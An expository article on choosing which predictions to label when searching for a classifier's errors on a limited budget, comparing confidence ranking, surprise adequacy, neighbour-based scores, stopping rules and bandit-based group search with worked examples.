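# Choosing which labels to check when searching for a classifier's errors on a limited budget

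## Finding a classifier's errors with a limited number of label checks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label an image "cat", a film review "positive" or a medical scan "benign". A classifier in daily use labels far more inputs than people can check, and some of its labels are wrong. Finding the errors requires getting true labels from a radiologist, a paid annotator or a laboratory test, which takes time and money. The problem is to choose a small number of inputs to check so that the checks find as many errors as possible, or the most important ones.

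*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) states the problem compactly. A fixed classifier has already made predictions on a pool of unlabelled inputs. Nobody retrains it during the search, and the searcher sees only its outputs. An oracle, meaning any person or test that supplies true labels, will answer B queries, where B is the budget. Each query (or check) gets the true label of one input, which shows whether the prediction was wrong. An acquisition rule scores the unchecked inputs and picks the next one to check.

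The running example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes in those pictures, so the classifier may rely on colour and ignore whiskers and noses. When given a picture of a white dog, it labels it "cat" with high confidence. Early papers call such a mistake an "unknown unknown". A plainer name is a high-confidence error, which means a wrong prediction made with confidence above a set threshold.

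The same problem now arises for large language models as well as image classifiers. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), the searcher has a fixed number of probing steps to find recurring patterns of failure.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers return a probability for every category and predict the category with the highest one. That highest probability is the confidence, written c(x) for an input x. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the model's own estimate of its accuracy, which need not match the true chance of being right. A classifier is calibrated when the two do match, so that predictions made with confidence c are right a fraction c of the time. For example, a calibrated classifier is wrong on one in twenty of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.95.

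The usual measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an assessor sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the inputs. Ji and colleagues also estimated this error for each class, using one neural network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes. Classes with low accuracy tended to be worse calibrated, so confidence was least reliable where errors were most common, though this result comes from only one network and one dataset.

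The searcher needs the error probability p(x), which is the probability that the prediction on x is wrong given everything checked so far. Unlike the confidence c(x), which is fixed during the search, p(x) can change after every check.

### A pool of 100 inputs

An invented pool makes these quantities concrete. It holds 100 images, and the classifier has labelled every one of them "cat".

| Group | Inputs | Confidence | Errors | Share wrong | Errors that confidence implies |
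|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.70 | 10 | 25% | 12 |
| B | 50 | 0.95 | 2 | 4% | 2.5 |
| C | 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Whole pool | 100 | | 20 | 20% | 15 |

The searcher can see the images and their confidences but not the error counts. Group C might be ten pale animals, of which eight are white dogs and two really are cats. They resemble one another, so a method that compares images could distinguish them from group B. Confidence alone would not separate them, because it is 0.95 for both groups.

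Suppose the budget is ten checks. Ten inputs drawn at random contain 2 errors on average, because the classifier mislabels a fifth of the pool, and about a third of such draws include nothing from group C. Uncertainty ranking checks inputs in order of increasing confidence and does not change the order in response to the answers. It uses all ten checks in group A and finds 2.5 errors on average, half an error more than random choice. Someone who knew about group C would check its ten members and find 8 errors.

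The average calibration error for this pool does little to reveal how overconfident the classifier is on group C. At confidence 0.70 the classifier is right 75% of the time, and at 0.95 it is right 83% of the time (50 of 60), so the expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.117, or about 0.09. That average combines group B, where confidence is almost exactly right, with group C, where it is off by 0.75. Recalibration would not help much. Replacing every 0.95 with 0.83 would correct the average, but groups B and C would still have the same confidence as each other, and group A would still come first in the ranking.

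The threshold for a high-confidence error also matters. At 0.9, ten of the pool's twenty errors qualify, eight of them in group C. At 0.65, the threshold Lakkaraju and colleagues used in their experiments, all twenty qualify.

### Three aims that call for different checks

People check labels for at least three reasons: to find errors, to estimate the error rate of the whole pool, or to get labelled examples for retraining the classifier, as in ordinary active learning. A set of checks that works well for one purpose can work very badly for another.

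*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes active search, active surveying and active learning by what each rewards. In active search, the reward is the number of members found of a wanted class, which here is the classifier's errors. Active surveying rewards low uncertainty about the size of the class, and active learning rewards a model that predicts well. The paper points out that a search can go very well and still leave the searcher with a model that is wrong about much of the pool, which doesn't matter if the only aim was to find members of the class.

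The example pool shows how the first two aims conflict. Checking all of group C finds 8 errors in ten checks, but using that 80% as the classifier's overall error rate would be badly wrong, since the true rate is 20%. Ten random checks find only 2 errors on average, but the error rate they estimate is correct on average.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, measured the conflict between the three aims on real classifiers. They tested 15 selection rules in 22 classification settings covering handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps, with budgets from 50 to 200 checks, and scored each rule on every aim. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) found the most errors. It picks inputs whose activations in the network are far from those of training examples in the predicted class and close to those of examples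 in another class. In an average of 125 checks, DSA found 105 errors, compared with about 16 for random selection.

The DSA sample was useless for estimating accuracy. Its estimates were off by 73 percentage points on average, because a sample made up mostly of errors makes the classifier look mostly wrong. Random selection had the smallest estimation error, about 2 points.

Retraining on DSA's choices lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, the worst result of the 15. The best rule, which picks inputs that exercise a wide range of the network's neurons, raised it by 4.37 points. DSA's average is negative because of two settings with Android malware, where accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points. Over the other twenty settings, DSA gained a little over 2 points, less than half of what the neuron-based rule gained on the same twenty. The conflict with retraining therefore seems real, but much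 milder than the conflict with estimation.

Active learning also differs from error searching because its methods belong to the training phase, as Lakkaraju and colleagues observe. They use each new label to refit the model, and many pick the inputs on which the model is least certain. Someone searching for errors has a finished classifier and wants to find both its high-confidence and low-confidence mistakes.

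### What one check is worth

Decision theory has a general measure of what an answer is worth. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, explain the value of information as a guide to how much a decision-maker should pay to learn something. Before learning it, the decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, utility being the number that says how good an outcome is. After learning it, they revise their probabilities and pick again. So, for the label of an input x:

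value of information = expected utility of the best choice after seeing the label, averaged over the possible labels − expected utility of the best choice now

*Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) states the same difference formally, as a non-negative number. It cannot fall below zero because a person who has seen the answer is still free to do what they would have done without it. It equals zero when no possible answer would change the choice. (The price of the label is a separate matter, to set against the value.)

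In error search, the choice in question is which inputs to check next. Each check can improve that choice by providing information about the rest of the pool. It may also expose an error directly, a benefit that the general definition leaves out.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, write the two payments as two terms of one sum. Their targets are useful compounds, but the algebra is the same for errors. Let V(error) be the number of errors that the best use of the remaining B − 1 checks would find, on average, if x turns out to be an error, and let V(no error) be the same number if it does not. Then:

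expected errors found, starting with x = p(x) + [ p(x) × V(error) + (1 − p(x)) × V(no error) ]

The first term favors checking labels where errors already look likely (exploitation), while the bracket favors checking where little is known, so that later choices are better (exploration).

In a three-input example from Garnett and colleagues, the bracket outweighs the first term. Two of the inputs are either both errors, with probability 0.3, or both correctly classified. The third is an error with probability 0.4, independently of the other two. The budget is two checks.

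Checking one of the pair first finds more errors on average than checking the lone input first, even though the lone input has the highest p(x). Starting with the lone input yields 0.4, and its answer reveals nothing about the pair, so the second check yields 0.3, for a total of 0.7. Starting with one of the pair yields only 0.3, but its answer helps the searcher choose the second check. If that input is an error, its twin is certainly one too, so the searcher checks the twin. If it is not, the searcher checks the lone input. The second check therefore yields 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, for a total of 0.88. Without the first answer, the best second check would be the lone input, which yields 0.4, so knowing the answer increases the expected number of errors found by 0.18.

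All of that 0.18 comes from the link between the two inputs. When errors are independent, checking one label gives no information about any other input, so the value of information is zero and only p(x) matters. In group C of the example pool, by contrast, one error is a reason to suspect nine similar images. But a searcher has to check one image from the group first, and at confidence 0.95 none looks likely to be misclassified.

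The value of exploring also depends on how many checks remain. With one check left, there are no later choices for its result to inform, so the best choice is the input with the highest p(x). Jiang and colleagues note that under the optimal policy the reward for exploration shrinks as the budget runs down. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, report that practitioners usually assume only one more test will follow, because weighing every possible sequence of tests is intractable. This shortcut is risky in error search because it removes the second term, and with it any value from exploring.

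### An estimate, a utility and a way of choosing

Any method for this problem needs three things, and methods differ in how they supply them. The first is an estimate of p(x) for the unchecked inputs. This may come directly from the classifier's confidence or from a surrogate model, a second model fitted to the checks made so far that predicts where the classifier errs.

It also needs a utility for the set of checks as a whole. The simplest utility counts errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues add one for each high-confidence error and subtract a fraction of the label's cost; when every label costs the same, the subtraction doesn't affect which input to check next. Other utilities count causes. Zhang and colleagues define a fault as the root reason behind a group of wrong predictions, and they count clusters of similar errors as well as individual errors. By that definition, the eight errors in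 group C might all come from one fault in how the classifier handles white dogs, and a searcher who spent the whole budget there would have found only that fault.

Some errors also do more harm than others. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) searched for failures of an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They weighted a failure 5 if the task called for an irreversible action and 1 if it was a read-only lookup. They replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios under several selection rules. With a budget of 50 trials, a rule that learned from each outcome recovered 86.1% of the weighted failures that could have been found with perfect hindsight, against 24.9% for an even spread of trials. The gap narrowed as the budget approached the full set of recordings, to 99.7% against 81.2% at 700 trials.

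Concentrating trials is more useful in that setting than in a pool of labels, because an agent can fail the same scenario repeatedly and each failure counts, whereas checking the same image twice finds nothing new. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also limit their claim to discovery. They note that spreading the trials over more items can be better for estimating average accuracy.

The third component is the selection rule, which uses the estimate and the utility to choose the next input to check. It may always take the input with the highest p(x), add a bonus for unfamiliar inputs, plan several checks ahead, or draw at random. The simplest combination of the three components, called uncertainty ranking, sets p(x) to 1 − c(x), uses the number of errors found as the utility, and checks inputs from lowest to highest confidence. This order can be fixed before any label is checked, and it would be optimal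 if confidence were exactly right for every input and finding one error gave no information about others.

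## Checking the least confident predictions first

Uncertainty ranking uses only the probabilities the classifier has already produced for each category, so scoring the pool requires no extra labels, second model or access to the training data. The searcher sorts the pool once and can send the whole batch to annotators together, because no choice depends on an earlier answer. The budget can also change midway. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) point out in *DeepGini* that if labelling stops early, annotators will already have checked the predictions most likely to be wrong.

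### Four ways to score uncertainty

The simplest score is least confidence, 1 − c(x). Three others use more of the classifier's output. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest probabilities, so a small margin means the classifier came close to predicting another category. Entropy, a measure from information theory, is −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities of the categories. It is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when all categories are equally probable. The DeepGini score, 1 − Σ qᵢ², is lowest and highest in the same cases.

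Suppose a classifier gives image 1 probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.05 for fox, and image 2 probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.20 for fox. The DeepGini score of image 1 is 1 − (0.50² + 0.45² + 0.05²) = 0.545.

| Score | Image 1 | Image 2 | Which to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.45 | Image 1 |
| Margin (low means uncertain) | 0.05 | 0.30 | Image 1 |
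| Entropy | 0.86 | 1.00 | Image 2 |
| DeepGini | 0.545 | 0.595 | Image 2 |

The scores rank the two images differently because image 2 has more probability spread over the categories that weren't predicted, which raises its entropy and DeepGini, while image 1 has a more probable second-place category.

Feng and colleagues present their DeepGini score as a measure of how likely a prediction is to be wrong. They reason that the score is the chance that two labels drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities would differ. But a classifier always predicts its top category, so if its probabilities are right, it is wrong on image 2 with probability 0.45, not the DeepGini score of 0.595. Only least confidence equals the error probability in that case, so it is the natural choice for counting errors.

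The choice among the four scores matters little in practice. With two categories, all four depend only on the confidence, so they always give the same order. With ten categories, Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, found that the four scores' results were within 1.4 percentage points of one another on every test set, on a scale where random order gets about 50%.

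### Why this order can be optimal

Checking the B least confident inputs finds the most errors on average if two assumptions hold. First, the classifier is calibrated on each individual input, so p(x) = 1 − c(x). Second, checking one input gives no information about the others, so p(x) stays the same for every unchecked input.

The proof works by exchange. Take any set of B inputs. The expected number of errors in it is the sum of 1 − c(x) over its members. Suppose the set leaves out x, one of the B least confident inputs in the pool. It must then contain some input y from outside those B, and c(y) is at least as high as c(x). Swapping y for x changes the expected number of errors by

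(1 − c(x)) − (1 − c(y)) = c(y) − c(x)

which is never negative. After at most B such swaps, the set consists of the B least confident inputs, and the expected count has not fallen at any step. So no other set can do better.

Using earlier answers to choose the next check does not help either. By the second premise, checking x finds an error with probability 1 − c(x), whatever the earlier answers were. An adaptive search may check different sets of B inputs depending on the answers, but none of those sets has a higher expected number of errors than the B inputs with the least confident predictions.

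In the example pool, the first premise fails in group C, where p(x) is 0.80 and 1 − c(x) is 0.05. Checking a group C image instead of a group A image finds 0.55 more errors on average, but would find 0.25 fewer if the confidences were accurate. The second premise also fails in group C, because the group's images resemble one another.

The first premise is also stronger than ordinary calibration, which only concerns averages over inputs with the same confidence. After recalibration, the example pool would be calibrated in the ordinary sense, but group C's errors would still be hidden by a confidence of 0.83. Ordinary calibration supports only the weaker claim that someone who sees just the confidences and picks all B inputs in advance cannot do better on average than by picking the least confident ones. Someone who can also see the images may do better.

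### What recalibration can and cannot change

A common remedy for misleading confidences is to recalibrate them by passing each one through a function f fitted to labelled data. If f is strictly increasing, the order of the confidences stays the same, so the searcher checks the same B inputs and finds the same errors. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves the corresponding result for language models that grade candidate answers. Recalibrating the grades this way can correct their general level, but it cannot change which answer gets the highest grade.

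Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the same argument about classifiers that give no prediction when their confidence is low. These classifiers use the same ranking but withhold the predictions a searcher would check.

They also discuss two methods that do affect the order. One, histogram binning, groups confidences into a few bins and gives every input in a bin the same new value. The searcher then has to break ties at random, so any useful order within a bin is lost.

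The other method, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's logits by the same number T. Logits are the raw scores, one per category, that the network converts into probabilities. The division can change the order of inputs ranked by confidence only when there are three or more categories, because the effect on the top probability then depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other categories. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has logits −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so uncertainty ranking starts with the second input. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so it starts with the first.

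Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare, and their experiments fit that view. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made three kinds of network better calibrated but barely changed the quality of their rankings. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the rankings most. The average depends on all five networks' outputs, so it can differ between inputs on which one of the networks was equally confident.

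Training a second model to predict which of the classifier's predictions are wrong can show whether a ranking has room to improve. If the second model cannot beat the classifier's own confidence at this task, the ranking is already close to the best available. If it can, it has picked up information about errors that the confidence does not reflect. In the example pool, a second model that could recognise pale dogs would easily beat the classifier's confidence. Rabanser and Papernot connect this test to multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration in which confidence matches accuracy within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall.

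### Using the training data and neighbouring inputs

Several methods also use a fixed ranking but base it on more than the classifier's output. One of the earliest is surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. It measures how much an input differs from the training inputs by comparing their activation traces, which are the values that the network's neurons take while processing each input.

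The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one, and its score is the negative logarithm of that density. The distance-based version is DSA, the rule that found the most errors in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. It is a ratio of two distances between traces:

DSA = distance from x to the nearest training input with the same predicted class ÷ distance from that training input to the nearest one with a different predicted class

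Suppose a new image labelled "cat" lies 4 units from the nearest training "cat", which lies 5 units from the nearest training "dog". The new image's DSA is 4/5, or 0.8. An image only 1 unit from the same training "cat" has a DSA of 0.2, so the searcher would check it after the first.

Some surprising inputs are not useful for testing a classifier. Kim and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign, which would be irrelevant to testing a classifier of animal photographs, however high its surprise score.

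DSA also takes far more computing than a confidence score, because it compares each new input with the whole training set. Weiss and Tonella needed more than 17 minutes to rank a test set of handwritten digits with DSA, against about a second with least confidence. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) cut the running time by up to 97%, but they also found that the results can depend heavily on randomness in the network's training. Researchers disagree about whether the extra computing improves the ranking, and Weiss and Tonella found DSA worse than plain confidence on all eight of their test sets.

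DATIS, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, uses the true labels of the training data. Those labels are already paid for, so they take nothing from the budget. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, set out the calculation. The method finds the k training inputs closest to x in the network's internal representation and gives each a weight of exp(−d²/s), where d is its distance from x and s is a scaling constant. The support for a class is the share of the total weight that belongs to neighbours with that label. Then:

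DATIS score = support for the best-supported other class ÷ support for the predicted class

Suppose the classifier labels an image "cat", and its three nearest training neighbours are a dog with weight 0.5, a cat with weight 0.3 and another dog with weight 0.2. The support is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", so the score is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Any score above 1 means that the nearby training labels favour a different answer from the classifier's. The score doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, so it can reveal an error even when the classifier's confidence is 0.99.

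A second step removes inputs that lie close to others already selected, since their errors may share a cause. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues explain that uncertainty scores need this step because the inputs they rank highest tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, where many inputs are alike. Li and colleagues report that DATIS beat 15 other methods at exposing errors across eight test subjects.

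A third method needs neither the training data nor its labels. Bao, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, mix the classifier's probabilities for an input with the average of its probabilities for similar inputs in the pool. In one of their examples, a network labelled a horse "bird" with 99% confidence but labelled the five most similar images "horse" with at least 99% confidence. Weighting the image and its neighbours equally lowers the confidence to about 50% and moves the image towards the front of the queue. The network labelled another image, of an aeroplane, correctly with only 32% confidence. It confidently labelled the neighbours "aeroplane" too, so including them would raise the image's confidence and move it back in the queue.

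All three methods may struggle with the white dogs. If the classifier has learned only colour, its internal representation may place a white dog among white cats. The dog would then look unsurprising, its nearest training labels would all be "cat", and its neighbours would support the wrong label. Bao and colleagues allow for measuring similarity with a separately trained network, which might also detect noses and whiskers. Even then, averaging would not help if the dog's nearest neighbours were other white dogs with the same wrong label.

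### Deciding when to stop

These methods rank the pool but don't determine how many predictions to check. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule based on the value of finding an error. If the next check has a probability r of finding an error, its expected profit is r × (value of finding an error) − (cost of a check), so the check is worth making only if r is above the cost divided by the value. If each label costs $1 and finding an error is worth $20, the break-even probability is 1/20, or 5%.

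Nobody knows r exactly, so AdaStop estimates it from the last 20 checks. It goes through the pool in DeepGini order, makes at least 50 checks, and stops when

errors in the last 20 checks ÷ 20 < cost of a check ÷ value of an error

Shen and colleagues tested AdaStop on a network that made 1,196 errors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. It found 945 of the errors (79%) by checking 2,348 labels (23.5%). If each check costs $1 and each error found is worth $20, the net value is 945 × 20 − 2,348 = $16,552, compared with $13,920 for checking every label. Across three image datasets and four network designs, AdaStop found 65–84% of the errors by checking 9–31% of the labels.

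The estimate of r is coarse, however. With 20 checks it can only be a multiple of 5%, so a threshold of 5% means stopping after 20 checks in a row without an error. That explains why every threshold from 1% to 5% gave the same stopping point. Shen and colleagues attribute this result to sharp drops in the error yield.

It also made the rule stop too soon. A variant that stopped only after 50 error-free checks in a row made about 940 more checks and found about 133 more errors. These extra checks had a yield of 14%, nearly three times the break-even rate, and raised the net value to $18,272.

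AdaStop also relies on the yield falling steadily as the search moves down the ranking. The yield did so in all three datasets, but Shen and colleagues accept that it may not when errors cluster in unexpected places. In the example pool, a searcher who happened to check group B before group C would see the yield fall to about 4% and might stop with eight of the twenty errors unfound. A searcher who reached group C first would find a run of errors, but AdaStop would use them only to decide whether to continue, not to reorder the remaining checks.

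## Learning from each answer where errors cluster

When a check exposes a confident mistake, the searcher can check similar inputs next. Uncertainty ranking has no step for this. Methods that include one assume that confident mistakes cluster in particular regions of the data, because the training data lacked some kind of input and the classifier learned a rule that fails on it. The classifier may be as confident inside such a region as elsewhere, so only true labels can show that its predictions there are wrong.

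### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), paid people to find such mistakes. Their example is a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any, so random checking is very slow. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without. Out of 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. Someone would have to read all 20,000 to find it, including about 1,000 harmless pages that were wrongly flagged.

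Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, looked for pages the classifier would get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, once trusted reviewers had confirmed the true label.

The scheme took several attempts to get right. At first, workers waited minutes or hours for a verdict, so the system began showing them the classifier's answer at once. Workers then looked for easy mistakes, which were harmless pages flagged as hate speech, and some submitted random pages and insisted the classifier was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues then set separate tasks for false positives and false negatives. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, paying the full 50 cents for a mistake made with 100% confidence and less for one made with 75%.

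Ipeirotis later explained the reasoning in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science. A classifier works within a "closed world" of the data at hand, whereas people can think of cases the data might be missing.

For comparison, reviewers checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. They found errors in 9% of the pages for the hate-speech classifier and 16% for a second classifier that detected adult content. Among the pages that workers submitted, the error rates were 27% and just over 25%, respectively. The classifier had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found.

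These rates somewhat overstate how well the workers did. Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the rates leave out every page they looked at and dropped. Attenberg and colleagues also concede that checking only low-confidence pages would have found the most errors. They still argue for paying people, because the classifier's low confidence already marks those pages as possible errors.

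They also tested whether the workers' errors had anything in common. They trained a new model on some of these errors to tell missed offensive pages from wrongly flagged harmless ones. It did fairly well on the rest, which would have been difficult if the errors had been unrelated. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, which suggests that the two methods found different kinds of mistake. However, part of the pattern may come from the workers, since earning a bonus for one page gave them a good reason to look for similar ones. According to *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018), a later version of the scheme placed more value on mistakes from diverse web addresses.

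### Sorting the pool into groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues handed the search to an algorithm and asked people only for true labels. Their method considers the inputs that the classifier put in one chosen class, where false positives are costly, with confidence above a threshold. Each check earns a reward:

reward = (1 if the prediction was wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × cost of the label

The cost ranges from 0 to 1. The searcher chooses γ, which was 0.2 in the experiments. For text, the cost rose with length, so finding an error earned 0.8 in the longest review and 1 in the shortest.

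The method first groups inputs that have similar features and similar classifier confidence. It does this because the classifier probably labelled two such inputs for the same reasons, so if one label is wrong, the other may well be too.

Each group has a description, such as "pale fur and no whiskers". A standard data-mining algorithm generates many candidate descriptions by finding combinations of features that often occur together. Each candidate gets a score, and lower is better. The score rises as the inputs that fit the description get farther from their own average, in features and in confidence. It falls as those inputs get farther from the averages of other candidates. Longer descriptions also score worse, because people have to read them.

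The task is then to choose descriptions that together cover every input at the lowest total score. Computer scientists call this the weighted set cover problem, and no known method solves it quickly for large pools. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a greedy shortcut:

1. For each description, count the inputs that it would newly cover and divide by its score.
2. Choose the description with the highest ratio.
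3. Repeat until every input has a group. An input that fits several chosen descriptions goes to the group with the nearest average.

Suppose "pale fur and no whiskers" covers 10 images with a score of 4, and "indoors" covers 60 with a score of 40. The ratios of images to score are 2.5 and 1.5, so the algorithm chooses the pale animals first. If six of those 10 images were also indoors, "indoors" would add only 54 new images, and its ratio would fall to 1.35.

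For a pool of N inputs, the total score from this shortcut is at most about ln N times the best possible, or 4.6 times for 100 inputs. This guarantee requires every score to be positive, which the formula doesn't ensure by itself because it subtracts some distances.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether the groups separated errors from correct predictions by calculating the entropy of the errors' distribution across groups. This entropy is low when a few groups hold most of the errors. Grouping by features and confidence together gave lower entropy than applying a standard clustering algorithm to either one alone, and 32–37% lower entropy than random groups of the same sizes.

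Entropy is a weak test of a partition, though, because it doesn't account for group size. Groups A, B and C in the example pool contain 10, 2 and 8 errors, which gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. Random groups of the same sizes would contain about 8, 10 and 2 errors, which gives the same entropy. But only the original partition has a group in which 80% of the predictions are wrong.

### Choosing a group for each check

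The second stage decides which group to check next. It treats each group as a slot machine with an unknown payout rate, a set-up known as a multi-armed bandit. The algorithm first checks one random input from every group. After that, it always picks the group with the highest value of

mean reward so far + √(2 ln n ÷ nᵢ)

where n is the total number of checks and nᵢ is the number in that group. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. After one check in each of three groups, the bonus is 1.48 for all of them, which is more than any check can earn. After 100 checks, 50 of them in one group, that group's bonus is down to 0.43. The mean reward encourages exploitation, and the bonus encourages exploration. *ProbeLLM* divides the search for language-model failures in a similar way, with one strategy for trying new topics and another for digging around a particular spot.

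Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that each machine's payout rate stays the same. Here, a group's error rate changes as it is searched, because the searcher never checks the same input twice. Group C begins with eight errors among ten images. If the first five checks all find errors, three errors remain among five images, so the chance of finding another has dropped from 80% to 60%. Estimating that chance from the mean reward would give 100%.

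Lakkaraju and colleagues handle the drift by giving older answers less weight:

weight of an earlier check = inputs left in the group now ÷ inputs left just after that check

After five checks in C, the first has a weight of 5/9, or 0.56, and the latest has a weight of 1. The weights in a group don't change while the algorithm checks other groups, since nothing in the group has changed. The mean reward becomes a weighted mean, and the bonus uses total weights in place of n and nᵢ. The five checks in C have a total weight of only 3.7, so the algorithm treats its estimate for C as less certain.

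The weighted mean itself would still be at its maximum after five straight errors. It falls only when a check finds a correct prediction, and the size of the fall depends on the order of the answers, which should be irrelevant. Finding five errors and one correct prediction leaves the same number of errors in the group whatever the order. But, ignoring label costs, the weighted mean is 0.89 if the correct prediction comes first and 0.75 if it comes last. The discount therefore reacts to chance as well as to the group running out of errors, although this version did best on three of the four datasets in the original tests.

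### Two assumptions about the errors

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that high-confidence errors occur in certain regions of the data and not at random. If every group had the same share of errors, no learning method would beat blind search, because an answer from one group would give no reason to search that group rather than another.

The other assumption is that the available features can tell these regions apart, even though the classifier failed to use them. White dogs differ from white cats in their noses and whiskers. If the searcher's features recorded only colour, the dogs and cats would end up in the same group, and finding one misclassified dog would lead the searcher to check many correctly classified cats.

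Both assumptions can fail. Han, Dong and Demartini object in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021) that errors may also be scattered outside the groups a search favours, where the search would skip them. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) reserves the word "blindspot" for a set of images that a person could describe and on which the classifier does much worse than elsewhere. A random handful of misclassified images also has a high error rate, but may fit no single description.

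Many methods compare images through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each image. *HiBug2* (2025) cites several studies in which clustering failures by their embeddings often gave incoherent groups. Popular embeddings mix many attributes, so images with similar embeddings may not share the attribute that caused the error.

The experiments give only limited support for the claim that errors cluster, because most of them created the clusters on purpose. Lakkaraju and colleagues removed whole subgroups from the training data for three of their four datasets, including every dog that wasn't black. Han and colleagues trained their classifier on three kinds of object and tested it on six. Lakkaraju and colleagues' fourth dataset is closer to ordinary use, because the classifier learned from reviews of electronics and was tested on reviews of books. These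 experiments can show that a method finds gaps in the training data, but not how often a working classifier's confident errors come from such gaps.

### The example pool

Suppose the method has sorted the example pool into groups that match A, B and C exactly. The first three checks, one in each group, find 0.25, 0.04 and 0.80 errors on average. If the check in C finds an error, seven of the nine images left in C are also errors. Using the remaining seven checks on those nine images then finds another 7 × 7/9 = 5.4 errors on average, for a total of 0.25 + 0.04 + 1 + 5.4, or about 6.7. Uncertainty ranking finds 2.5, and someone who knew about group C from the start would find 8.

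The figure of 6.7 applies only when the first check in C finds an error. One time in five, that check lands on a real cat, and a searcher who then spends the other seven checks in group A finds about 2 errors in all. The average over both cases is 5.8. Even this average is correct only if the searcher prefers C to A whenever C's first check finds an error, including the quarter of cases in which A's first check finds one too.

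The bandit algorithm would also leave C sooner than this searcher. Suppose that the first checks in A and B find no errors, and that three checks in C find an error, another error and then a real cat. Leaving out label costs, C has a weighted mean of 0.62 and a bonus of 1.08, for a total of 1.70. A and B have means of zero but bonuses of 1.75, so the sixth check goes to one of them. The bonus makes more sense over hundreds of checks, when a few exploratory checks use only a small share of the budget. Lakkaraju and colleagues set their budget at 20% of the candidate inputs, in datasets of 10,000 to 50,000 items.

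The result also depends on how the method divides the pool. Grouping by confidence alone would merge B and C into one group of 60 images with ten errors, or 17%. Even a searcher who knew both groups' error rates exactly would prefer group A, at 25%, and so make the same choices as uncertainty ranking. Within the merged group, only one check in six, on average, would land on one of the ten images in C.

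Too many groups are just as bad. If the method cut the pool into ten groups of ten, checking one label from each would use up the whole budget before the answers could guide any further checks. Even if C were one of the ten groups, the searcher would find 2 errors on average, the same as by choosing at random.

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, found a similar limit when ranking the weaknesses of language models. With 25 checks spread equally across 25 clusters of test questions, or about one per cluster, the estimated ranking had almost no relation to the true one. Ranking weaknesses is a different aim from counting errors, but in either case one answer gives very little information about a cluster's failure rate.

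One remedy is to let an answer in one group change the estimates for others. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did this when testing the airline-booking agent, where the smallest budget was too small for one trial per scenario. Their method fits a model to all the outcomes so far and predicts each scenario's failure rate from features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment. That prediction counts as two real trials, and every scenario also starts with one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. If the model predicts a failure rate of 80% for an untried scenario, the starting estimate is (1 + 1.6) ÷ 4, or 65%. Four successful trials would lower it to 2.6 ÷ 8, or about 33%.

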